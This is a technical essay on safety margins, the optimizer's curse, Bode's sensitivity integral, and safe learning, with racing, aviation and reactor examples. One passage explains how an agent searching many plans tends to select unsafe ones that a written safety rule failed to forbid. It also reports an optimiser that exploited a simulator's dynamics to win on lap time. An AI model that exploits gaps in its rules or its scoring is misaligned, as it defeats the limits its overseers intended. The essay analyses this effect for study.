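A *chance constraint* requires the system to stay within a limit with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. If the errors are normally distributed, this means keeping a margin of a fixed number of standard deviations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that such a margin is also a robust constraint whose uncertainty set is an ellipsoid. In the antenna example, the design based on the ellipsoid had an unwanted signal of 0.065, compared with 0.110 for a design that guarded against all the worst cases together.

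*Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates* (2025) applies chance constraints to a section of the Barcelona-Catalunya circuit. The fastest line computed without a margin was infeasible once the disturbances were included. Two plans with margins met the required probability of safety, but one lost less lap time. The slower plan left out the driver's corrections, so its predicted errors grew along the track. The faster one included the driver steering back after each disturbance, which keeps the errors small and allows a narrower margin.

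A chance constraint restricts how often the car crosses the limit, but not how far. *Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Racing in Adverse Conditions* instead constrains the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The controller plans with ten models of the car at once, each with different tyre properties. In experiments on a Lexus LC 500, this controller performed reliably, while one that planned with a single model could lose control on a poor surface.

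### Repeated exposure

A margin that looks generous for one encounter with the edge may be far too small for a thousand. If errors are normal, a margin of three standard deviations fails with a probability of 0.00135. Over n independent encounters, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)ⁿ,

which is 74% for n = 1,000.

In the table, the friction in front of the wall varies independently from one approach to the next, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The driver always plans for a value some number of standard deviations below the mean.

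| Margin (standard deviations) | Speed allowed at 50 m | Failure in 1 approach | In 1,000 approaches | In 1 million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.0 m/s | 2.3% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 3 | 28.7 m/s | 0.135% | 74% | almost certain |
| 4 | 28.4 m/s | 0.003% | 3.1% | almost certain |
| 5 | 28.0 m/s | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 25% |
| 6 | 27.7 m/s | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Widening the margin from three to five standard deviations reduces the chance of a crash in 1,000 approaches from 74% to 0.03%, and it lowers the driver's speed by only 0.7 m/s. The bell curve falls so steeply that the margin needs to grow only slowly with the number of approaches. To keep the total risk at 1%, a driver needs a margin of 2.3 standard deviations for a single approach, 4.3 for a thousand and 5.6 for a million.

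Because of the same steepness, the best margin depends only weakly on how large a loss a crash causes. Suppose each standard deviation of margin causes a loss of p per approach and a crash causes a loss of C. Widening the margin reduces the expected total loss until the height of the standard bell curve at the margin falls to p/C. The best margin is 3.5 standard deviations if C is 1,000 times p, and 5.1 if C is a million times p.

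#### Fat tails

These margins assume that errors follow a bell curve. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that engineers should count margins in standard deviations only if they have strong reasons to believe the errors are random with "light tails", meaning that large errors are extremely rare. Many real quantities have fat tails. For example, a road may have slightly more or less grip than expected on most days and be covered in oil on one day in a thousand.

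A common model of such errors is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. With the same standard deviation as the bell curve, it gives a 0.16% probability of an error larger than five standard deviations, about 5,600 times the bell curve's probability. Over 1,000 encounters, a five-standard-deviation margin then has an 80% chance of failing at least once, instead of 0.03%. Restoring the 0.03% would take a margin of about 90 standard deviations. The driver in the table can't keep that margin, because 45 standard deviations already use up all the friction.

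An engineer who knows only the mean and standard deviation of the error can guarantee even less. For any distribution, the probability that an error lies more than k standard deviations from the mean in the dangerous direction is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is still 3.8% for k = 5. To justify a small margin with a low failure rate, the engineer needs evidence about rare errors, and a few hundred test runs provide very little of it.

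A standard deviation also measures only the errors the engineer has thought of. In the earlier drone trials, the barrier filter was set up for too small an obstacle, and no analysis of sensor noise would have revealed that mistake.

#### Correlated errors

The figure of 74% assumes a new, independent error at every encounter. If the driver instead misjudges the friction once and uses the same wrong value for 1,000 approaches on an unchanging road, a margin of three standard deviations keeps the chance of any failure at 0.135%. However, if the margin is too small, it is too small on all 1,000 approaches. The expected number of failures per run of 1,000 approaches is 1.35 in both cases, but a shared error concentrates the failures in a few runs instead of spreading them over many.

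The shared error is the better case for a single car, because the driver can crash only once. But if 1,000 cars run the same software on the same wet road, a shared error creates a small chance that they all crash on the same day.

Correlation also undermines the smaller margin that Bertsimas and Sim obtain from independent errors. If all 100 errors in the robot's position come from one badly calibrated sensor, they no longer cancel out, so the robot can be off by the full metre and a 37 cm margin is too small. Errors in tyre grip are correlated in this way, since a road that is wet in one corner is probably wet in the next.

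### Why optimisation makes errors worse

So far the errors have been unrelated to the agent's decisions, but the odds of crossing the edge change when the agent uses its estimates to decide where to operate.

A driver who goes exactly as fast as an unbiased estimate of the limit allows will exceed the true limit half the time if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Choosing the highest of several estimates makes this more likely. Suppose ten lanes have the same grip, an engineer estimates the grip of each one independently, and the driver picks the lane with the highest estimate. That estimate is too high unless all ten are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the driver exceeds the limit 99.9% of the time. On average, the chosen estimate is 1.5 standard deviations too high.

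A margin of two standard deviations would fail only 2.3% of the time in a single lane, but it fails 21% of the time when the driver chooses among ten lanes. The driver needs 2.8 standard deviations to bring the risk back to 2.3%. With the standard deviation of 0.02 used in the table, the wider margin reduces speed by about another 0.3 m/s, so a driver who knows the correction is necessary loses little speed by making it.

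Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option turns out worse than estimated by an average of 0.85.

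The effect shrinks as the options become more different, because the truly best option is then chosen more often. In *Correction to* (2007), Smith and Winkler found that it shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

#### Gaps in a stated boundary

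Researchers in AI safety worry about a stronger version of this effect. The errors in Smith and Winkler's example are purely random, but a written safety rule can also permit some unsafe actions by mistake. Safety rules usually reduce performance because they forbid some high-scoring but dangerous actions. If a rule misses one of these, that action is likely to be among the best that remain.

Suppose one in every 1,000 plans that a rule permits is unsafe. An agent that picks a permitted plan at random gets an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. If the agent instead compares 1,000 permitted plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is unsafe, and with 10,000 plans this is practically certain. If the unsafe plans score highest, the agent picks one, so a more thorough search turns a 0.1% error rate into near-certain failure even though the rule is unchanged.

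*Gradient-free Multi-domain Optimization for Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes an optimiser that searched for the settings that gave a simulated car its fastest lap. It found extremely rare combinations that exploited the simulator's dynamics. When the researchers added the slightest random noise, the car crashed almost 40% of the time. The optimiser was scored only on speed, and the fastest settings worked reliably only without noise.

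### Correcting for the choice

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate before comparing the options. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a description of how the true values are spread, and moves each estimate towards the prior's mean, with less precise estimates moving further.

Suppose the ten lanes now differ. Their true friction coefficients have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the estimates have errors of the same size. The highest of ten estimates then averages 0.91, but the true friction of the chosen lane averages only 0.85. Because the prior and the measurement are equally precise, the Bayesian rule sets each corrected estimate halfway between the measurement and 0.80. This lowers an estimate of 0.91 to 0.855 and, on average, removes the exaggeration. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.035, and a margin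 of twice that amount is too small 2.3% of the time, however many lanes the driver compared.

A margin is still needed after the correction, because a driver who drives exactly at the corrected estimate is over the limit half the time. The correction also relies on a good prior, which can come from the options themselves if there are enough of them. This approach is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one a year later used it. But if one lane is icy and the prior gives ice zero probability, the corrected estimate for that lane can be worse than the raw one.

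*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, introduced the curse and this remedy to readers interested in AI safety. Gaps in a boundary are harder to correct than noisy estimates, because a prior helps only with errors that someone has thought to describe.

Another remedy is to measure the chosen option again. The choice favoured an estimate that was too high, but it cannot affect a new measurement. If the driver tests the chosen lane once more and relies only on the new result, the chance of being over the limit returns to one half without a margin and to 2.3% with a margin of two standard deviations. If the system might fail catastrophically, the new test must also be safe.

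#### Calibrating how far an agent may go

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem for agents that already have a safe policy and could switch to a better but untested one. The safe policy's record shows which actions it took and how often they broke a constraint. An engineer can use this record to estimate the new policy's risk without running it, by giving more weight to the actions that the new policy would take more often.

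Prinster and colleagues point out that estimating the risk of many policies, from cautious to aggressive, and picking the most aggressive one that looks safe tends to select one whose risk has been underestimated. The same problem arises in the example of the ten lanes.

Prinster and colleagues allow the new policy to make any action at most β times as likely as the safe policy does. A small β keeps the agent close to the safe policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy almost freely. The method starts with a small β and raises it step by step. Every value up to the chosen one must pass the test, so a single lucky estimate at a large β is not enough. The method also corrects for the limited amount of data. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss then stays below a level α chosen by the user. The cap also limits how far an optimiser can search for gaps, because an action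 that the safe policy never takes stays forbidden.

The experiments covered answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that could not be made and so had no value. The guarantee holds only on average, so it is a kind of chance constraint rather than a hard one. It also assumes that the environment stays the same while the policy changes.

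### A filter that adapts to grip

A margin can also be narrower if the system knows more about its surroundings. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) described a safety filter for cars that adjusts to the track and the grip. Its core is a neural network that approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi reachability value function. They call the network a certificate but stress that nobody has formally verified it.

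The network receives the state of the car, the shape of the track over the next 254 m, the friction coefficient and the strength of the disturbances to guard against. It covers friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. In simulation, the filtered car averaged 5.3 m/s at a coefficient of 0.4 and 13.1 m/s at 0.92. A car with a fixed speed plan that was safe across this range would always have to drive at the lower speed.

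#### What the 3.1% measures

Sahin and colleagues installed the filter in a full-size electric car and tested it on a dry skidpad, a paved area for handling tests. A professional driver tried to leave the marked corridor, and the filter kept the car inside in every session. The car reached an acceleration of 0.99 g, close to the limit of its tyres. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way to the driver.

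An automatic racing controller then drove timed laps with three versions of the certificate. On an oval track, it averaged 18.43 seconds with a certificate trained on the skidpad's own tracks, 18.08 seconds with one trained only on other circuits, and 17.85 seconds with one that the team had adjusted using data from the site. The abstract's statement that lap time "varies by only 3.1%" refers to the gap between the slowest and fastest of these averages. The comparison shows that a certificate can work on an unfamiliar track without losing much time, but it doesn't show how much the filter slows the car, because all three versions used the filter.

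Sahin and colleagues report no laps of the real car without the filter, so their results don't show how the filter affects its lap time. They also simulated an unfiltered car, but they deliberately set its controller to demand too much of the tyres. It left the track in every trial, so there is no lap time to compare. A skilled driver who stays on the track without help might be faster or slower than the filtered car.

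In the simulations, one version of the filter assumed that friction might be up to 10% higher or lower than the stated value and used the most pessimistic result in that range. On 11 unfamiliar tracks with a friction coefficient of 0.92, this reduced the average speed from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s, about 3%. That is similar to the loss of about 5% that the square-root rule for the braking car predicts for 10% less grip. At other friction levels, the loss ranged from 0.5% to 8%. Neither version left the track in any of its 330 trials at 0.92, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.9%.

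In these tests, Sahin and colleagues counted the car as leaving the track only when its centre of gravity crossed the boundary, so half of the car could be outside without a violation. A filter for a track with walls would need an additional margin of at least half the car's width.

#### When more caution is not safer

In simulations with a true friction coefficient of 0.92, errors of up to about 0.1 in the value given to the filter did no harm. When the value was 0.2 too high, the car left the track in 43% of trials. When it was 0.2 too low, the car still left the track in 40%, even though underestimating friction should be the cautious mistake. With an error of 0.3 in either direction, the failure rate was about 90%.

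For a car braking in a straight line, underestimating the grip is always safe because the car stops early. In a bend, a car with more grip than expected responds more sharply to the same steering command, so a correction meant for a slippery road can carry it over the opposite boundary. A robust constraint must therefore hold for every grip value in the range, not only the lowest. On a slippery surface, overestimating the grip was still much worse than underestimating it. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of trials when the filter used 0.92, but in 17% when it used 0.52.

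On the real car, the team tried stated values from 0.80 to 1.00, and the filter kept the car in the corridor each time. They did not try the values at which the simulated car began to fail.

Too much caution caused failures in a racing study as well. In *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026) simulated a car overtaking slower ones on four tracks. Their barrier condition has a setting, γ, which is the largest share of the safety margin around an opponent that the car may use up in one time step. A smaller γ is therefore more cautious. A run succeeded if the car drove for 200 seconds without colliding or leaving the track.

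| Setting | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.05 (most cautious) | 10 |
| γ = 0.15 | 53 |
| γ = 0.30 | 58 |
| γ = 0.50 | 58 |
| γ = 0.70 | 57 |
| γ = 0.95 (boldest) | 11 |
| Adjusted during the race | 67 |

The most cautious setting did no better than the least cautious. A likely reason is that a very strict condition often conflicts with the track boundaries and the car's limits. The software may then relax its constraints, in which case the condition no longer guarantees anything.

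In the last row, a learned policy chose γ from moment to moment and usually became more cautious as the cars got closer. It had the highest total, but with 100 runs per setting, its lead of nine over the best fixed values could be due to chance. The best fixed γ for each track, chosen separately, would have given a total of 69, slightly more than the learned policy. That figure is probably too high because it comes from picking the best of six noisy results on every track.

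## Do the laws of feedback force a trade-off?

A margin must also cover the deviations a controller fails to correct. A pilot who wants to fly just below a ceiling needs more room if gusts move the jet by 20 m than if they move it by 2 m. Better control reduces some of these deviations, but a theorem Hendrik Bode published in 1945 shows that it usually increases others. The theorem is one of the strongest arguments that performance and robustness must trade off.

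### The sensitivity function

*Feedback* means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to correct it. An autopilot, for example, compares the jet's altitude with the target and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The correction always comes slightly late, which hardly matters if the disturbance changes slowly. But if the disturbance reverses quickly, the correction for an upward push may arrive when the push is already downward, making the deviation larger.

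The *sensitivity function* S describes this effect at each frequency. Suppose a disturbance would make the jet's altitude swing by 10 m without feedback. Feedback multiplies this swing by |S|. At a frequency where |S| is 0.1, the swing shrinks to 1 m. Where |S| is 2.4, it grows to 24 m, so the jet's target altitude must be at least 24 m below the ceiling.

The function is

S = 1/(1 + L),

where L, the loop gain, describes how a signal changes when it passes once through the controller and the aircraft. L is a complex number because both the size and the timing of the signal change. Strong feedback makes L large and S small, but S becomes very large if L is close to −1.

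### Bode's integral

Bode's theorem concerns the total of ln|S| over all frequencies ω:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles).

An unstable pole p is the rate at which a deviation grows without control, in proportion to e^(pt). With a pole of 6 rad/s, a deviation doubles every 0.12 seconds. (If a pole is a complex number, only its real part counts.)

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the system is stable without control, the total is zero, so suppression and amplification balance. For example, halving disturbances over a band 5 rad/s wide means doubling them over another 5 rad/s band, or increasing them by 7% over a 50 rad/s band. Unstable poles make the total positive, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

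The theorem assumes a linear system whose properties do not change over time, and a controller that keeps it stable. For systems with one input and one output, L must also fall faster than 1/ω at high frequencies (Grauer, 2025, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*). Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to every controller.

Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, made the theorem famous in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published as Stein (2003). He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who leaves a mound somewhere for every hole.

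In theory, the designer could spread the amplification so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it would do no harm. Stein objected that L would then have to follow its calculated values precisely even at very high frequencies, where structures bend, actuators lag and models fail. The loop behaves as designed only up to a certain frequency, which he called the *available bandwidth*, and nearly all the amplification has to fit below it.

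Take an aircraft with an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s and an unstable pole at 6 rad/s. The peak of |S|, which we can call M, is smallest if the amplification is the same at all frequencies up to 40 rad/s. Then

40 ln M = 6π, so M = 1.60.

A controller that does nothing except keep the aircraft stable must therefore amplify some disturbances by at least 60%. If it must also reduce disturbances tenfold below 5 rad/s, the remaining 35 rad/s have to absorb more:

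5 ln 0.1 + 35 ln M = 6π, so M = 2.38.

For an aircraft that is stable without control, the same tenfold reduction requires a peak of only 1.39.

### Why a high peak leaves less room for model errors

If L equals −1 at some frequency, an oscillation at that frequency returns around the loop at full strength and never dies out. The distance between L and −1 is |1 + L|, which equals 1/|S|. A peak |S| of 1.60 therefore means a smallest distance of 0.62, and a peak of 2.38 means 0.42. A model error that shifts L by that distance toward −1 brings the loop to the edge of instability.

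Engineers usually express this tolerance as two margins. The *gain margin* is how much stronger or weaker the loop's response can get before the system becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* is how much further the correction can lag, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. By the formulas Grauer gives, a peak of 1.60 guarantees that the system stays stable if the response is 2.7 times as strong as assumed or lags by another 36 degrees. A peak of 2.38 guarantees only 1.7 times or 24 degrees. The actual margins can be larger, but an engineer cannot infer that from the peak alone.

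### The X-29, the Gripen and Chernobyl

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift and adds weight. At subsonic speeds, the point where the lift acted moved forward, making the X-29 highly unstable, with a pole of up to 6 rad/s. The gain in aerodynamic performance thus made the aircraft harder to control.

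Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and assumed that the controller had to perform well up to 3 rad/s, which gave a smallest possible peak of about 1.75. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, but a controller based on his calculation reached at most 35. Several design teams had used advanced software to search for a controller that met the rules, and none had found one. The X-29 received an exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

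Grauer checked this analysis against detailed models of the aircraft and confirmed the figure of 40 rad/s. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers, but Grauer attributed it mainly to the actuators and the control law. Lead compensation, a change to the control law that helps the correction arrive earlier, had raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 rad/s. So the limit depends partly on the controller, which Stein had denied.

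In the most unstable flight condition Grauer modelled, the X-29's peak was 2.0 with the backup control system and 2.7 with the main one, both above Stein's minimum. Grauer also tried the method on the X-59, a quiet supersonic jet that is about half as unstable, and found the predicted peaks too low. He concluded that the calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise for designing a controller.

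The Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing on an early test flight in February 1989. Investigators attributed the accident to unstable oscillations after the control surfaces reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993 before a further redesign succeeded.

The limit on how fast a control surface can turn lowers the available bandwidth for large movements. A surface that turns at up to 60 degrees per second can follow a command that swings by 1.5 degrees at up to 40 rad/s, but it can follow a 10-degree swing only up to 6 rad/s. For a pole of 3 rad/s, roughly the Gripen's, this drop in bandwidth raises the smallest possible peak from about 1.3 to 4.8. A controller can therefore pass every test with small commands and fail with a large one.

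The safe set of an unstable system with limited controls also has an edge when no obstacle is nearby. If a deviation x grows at the rate px and the controls can push back at a rate of at most U, they can reduce it only while x is below U/p. Beyond that point, the deviation keeps growing even at full control.

Stein interpreted the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 this way. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. The rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power. While preparing for an experiment, the operators let the power fall to 30 megawatts, then raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods. Only six to eight rods remained in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. The operators had also disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

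When the experiment began and the steam increased, the controller inserted all the rods available to it at full speed, but they were too few and too slow. By one estimate, the power reached 300,000 megawatts, about 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

From the final rise in power, Stein estimated an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 rad/s, much slower than the X-29's. He compared stabilizing it to balancing a 3 m broomstick, which is fairly easy for a person who can move freely. The disaster is therefore weak evidence for a trade-off imposed by Bode's integral. The operators had used up the control authority needed to stay in the safe set, and Stein believed the automatic shutdown could still have saved the plant shortly before the end.

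### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

In the 1970s, control engineers had a standard method for designing optimal controllers, called *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control. It minimises the average of squared deviations and squared control effort in a linear system with Gaussian noise. One part of the controller estimates the state from noisy measurements, and the other chooses the best action for that estimate. If the controller can measure the whole state exactly, the optimal design always has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed when the controller has to rely on estimates.

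Doyle proved this with an unstable system that has two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the actuator divided by its assumed strength. The system is unstable if m exceeds

1 + 1/(df),

where f grows with the penalty on deviations and d grows with the assumed strength of the disturbances. Both are always greater than 4, so an actuator 6.25% stronger than assumed is enough to destabilise the system in every case. If the designer sets both the penalty and the disturbance strength to 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough. Demanding smaller deviations thus makes this optimal controller more fragile.

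The system itself does not require such fragility. If y is the measured deviation and ẏ its rate of change, the simple rule

u = −25y − 10ẏ

keeps Doyle's system stable for every m above 0.2. In practice, an engineer would have to filter the noise out of ẏ, which narrows this range, but it would still be far wider than that of the LQG controller. Doyle's result therefore shows that a controller can be optimal on average and extremely fragile. It does not show that good performance always requires fragility, and Doyle himself suggested giving up some optimality in the estimate to gain robustness.

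### What robustness costs on average

More recent theorems estimate how much performance a robust controller loses. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies linear systems that face both random noise and an adversary who chooses the worst disturbances. A parameter γ sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for disturbances, so a larger γ means a weaker attack. When the controller can measure the whole state, the average performance loss from preparing for the adversary falls roughly as 1/γ⁴, so doubling γ reduces the loss about sixteenfold.

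The loss is small if the controls can influence every part of the state well, and large if disturbances can easily excite the system. A small example shows how uneven the trade-off can be. At each step, a deviation x becomes x + u + w, where w is the disturbance and the controller chooses u = −kx. The average cost in the table is the mean of x² + u² when w is random with variance one. The worst-case cost is the largest possible ratio of total x² + u² to total w².

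| k | Average cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (best on average) | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 1 (best in the worst case) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers the worst-case cost by 10% and raises the average cost by only 0.4%. Full protection against the worst case raises the average cost by 24%. The two goals conflict, but a designer can often gain some robustness with only a small increase in average cost.

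Fragile systems are also harder to learn to control. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower limit on the extra cost of a linear controller that any algorithm learns from N recorded runs. With one unknown parameter, this limit is

H/(4FN),

where H measures how strongly an error in the parameter worsens the controller, and F how much each run reveals about the parameter. In an example based on Doyle's, lowering both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort by a factor of 100 raises H about 1,000 times, while F barely changes. The algorithm then needs about 1,000 times as many runs to reach the same extra cost. The limit applies only once N is large, and to the hardest system close to the assumed one. Lee and colleagues recommend experiments that reveal the most important parameters, and machines designed to be easier to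 control.

Stability alone need not restrict a learned controller. *React to Surprises* (2025) adds a neural network to an existing stabilising controller. The network receives only the difference between the model's predicted state and the actual state. If the network meets certain smoothness and stability conditions, the whole system remains stable, and every controller that makes the system stable in this sense can take this form. This version of the theorem assumes a perfect model and exact state measurements, so it does not cover the model errors that make a high peak dangerous.

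### When the law stops mattering

The table extends the earlier example to other bandwidths. It gives the smallest possible peak for a stable system and for one with an unstable pole at 6 rad/s.

| Available bandwidth | Stable system, tenfold reduction below 5 rad/s | Unstable system, stability only | Unstable system, tenfold reduction below 5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rad/s | 2.15 | 2.57 | 7.57 |
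| 40 rad/s | 1.39 | 1.60 | 2.38 |
| 60 rad/s | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| 100 rad/s | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| 400 rad/s | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

With 400 rad/s of available bandwidth, the controller can suppress slow disturbances tenfold and amplify faster ones by only 8%. The conservation law still holds, but it hardly affects the margin the system needs. With 20 rad/s, the same task is practically impossible. Stein's rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, or 60 rad/s here. The theorem therefore supports a serious trade-off only for systems that need nearly all their available bandwidth.

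Faster actuators can increase that bandwidth, and choosing a better measurement can also help. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, calculated how strongly a person balancing a stick must amplify errors in what they see. By their formula, with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds and a light stick 1.5 m long, someone who watches a point 1 m up the stick amplifies some errors by a factor of at least 2.6. If they watch a point 0.5 m up, the factor is at least 15, because the lower point can appear still while the stick is moving.

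Neural networks and other nonlinear controllers fall outside Bode's theorem, although a smooth one behaves almost linearly when deviations are small. They still need enough information about the state. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, 2026) states the classic threshold for linear systems without noise, which is that information must flow from the sensors to the controls faster than the sum of the unstable poles. For a pole of 6 rad/s, this threshold is only about 8.7 bits per second, far less than an aircraft's sensors supply. *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) derives a similar requirement for nonlinear sensors. Precise control despite noise requires more information.

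A controller can also avoid the trade-off when disturbances are predictable. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyses a controller that uses time delays to cancel disturbances that almost repeat, such as vibrations from a rotating machine. With suitable settings, it suppresses these disturbances without amplifying any others, and the integral of ln|S| is negative. This is possible because L falls only as 1/ω at high frequencies, more slowly than the usual form of Bode's theorem assumes. The design also requires the controlled system to be stable and accurately modelled. Any extra lag in real hardware would make L fall faster, so some amplification would probably return at high frequencies.

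A sensor that detects a disturbance before it arrives lets the controller prepare for it. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) examines a system with ten state variables, each of which must stay between −1 and 1. Previewing disturbances up to six steps ahead raises the largest disturbance for which a safe set exists to about 0.22, but a longer preview does not raise it further. *Control Barrier Functions for Linear Continuous-Time Input-Delay Systems with Limited-Horizon Previewable Disturbances* (2024) shows that even a short preview lets a safety filter intervene less often. The benefit shrinks as the actuators become stronger, because they can then counter the worst disturbance without preview.

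## What does it cost to learn where the edge is?

An agent that learns behind a perfect filter never fails, but someone must already know where the edge is to build that filter. Without this knowledge, the agent has to find the edge by trying actions that may cross it, and it can fail often. In one standard test, a simulated hand learns to turn a pen without dropping it. Agents trained with constrained policy optimisation failed an average of 6,667 times during training (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*).

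An agent with no prior knowledge cannot guarantee that it will avoid failure while it learns. Suppose a machine has two unlabelled buttons, and one of them destroys it. The agent can't tell which, so the first button it presses could be the wrong one. It can avoid the risk by pressing neither, but then it learns nothing. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) therefore calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

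An agent can start from one known safe action, but if a machine has a hundred buttons, pressing the safe one reveals nothing about the other 99. The agent also needs a reason to believe that an untried action is safe. One possible reason is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the action can change safety only by a limited amount. Another is a model whose error has a known bound, because a policy that is safe in every world the bound allows is also safe in the real one.

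### Halving the gap

Let a be a setting that the agent controls, such as how late a car brakes, and let its safety be

g(a) = 1 − a.

The car fails if g is negative, so the edge is at a = 1. The agent isn't given the formula for g, only that a = 0 is safe and that g changes by at most 2 per unit of a.

At a = 0, the agent measures a safety of 1. Even if safety fell as fast as possible, it would not drop below zero before a = 0.5, so the agent may move to 0.5. There it measures a safety of 0.5 and moves to 0.75, then to 0.875. Each step halves the gap to the edge, so the agent never reaches it, but after seven steps the gap is below 1%.

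The agent's pace depends on what it assumes about smoothness. If it assumes safety can change by up to L per unit, each step multiplies the gap to the edge by 1 − 1/L. With L = 1, the true value, it reaches the edge in one step. A higher L slows it down, and with L = 10 it needs 44 steps to close 99% of the gap. If the assumed L is too low, the agent can fail. With L = 0.5, its first step takes it to a = 2, far beyond the edge.

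The agent must also be able to measure how safe it is. If it observed only that it had survived at a = 0.5, the edge could be at that point, and it could not justify another step.

Suppose performance equals a. Compared with operating at the edge, the agent then loses 1 unit on its first run, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. These losses never add up to more than 2 units.

Noise makes learning much slower. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging n measurements reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/√n. To know the safety of a setting to within ε, at two standard deviations, the agent needs (0.2/ε)² measurements, so halving ε takes four times as many. The agent needs 16 measurements for ε = 0.05 and 400 for ε = 0.01.

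The total loss no longer has a limit either. Suppose every run adds equally useful information and the agent always stays two standard errors from the edge. On run k, the agent is 0.2/√k from the edge, so it loses about 0.4√K units over K runs. Over 10,000 runs, it loses about 40 units, an average of 0.004 per run.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, applies this approach to functions whose shape is unknown. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several safety constraints and used it to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor. The algorithm starts with at least one setting known to be safe and repeats four steps:

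1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones.
2. Certify every setting that must be safe given the lower bounds on safety at settings already certified and the limit L on how fast safety can change.
3. Within the certified set, find the settings that might perform best and those that might allow the set to grow.
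4. Try whichever of these settings is the most uncertain.

At first, the algorithm mostly explores the boundary of the certified set, where uncertainty tends to be highest. Later it alternates between expanding the set and improving performance. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents a more recent variant that also narrows each confidence interval to its overlap with earlier ones, so the certified set never shrinks.

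Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every setting tried is safe. The number of trials needed to come within ε of the best reachable performance grows roughly as 1/ε². A setting is reachable if an agent that knew safety to within ε could certify it from its starting point. In the halving example with ε = 0.05, the reachable settings are those up to 0.95. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses a similar definition but replaces the limit L with the Gaussian process's predictions.

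The proof requires confidence intervals wide enough to contain the true function everywhere and at all times. Calculating their width requires an upper bound on the function's norm, a number that describes how irregular the function is. Engineers can rarely derive this bound from what they know about a machine. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt had instead set the width by a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations.

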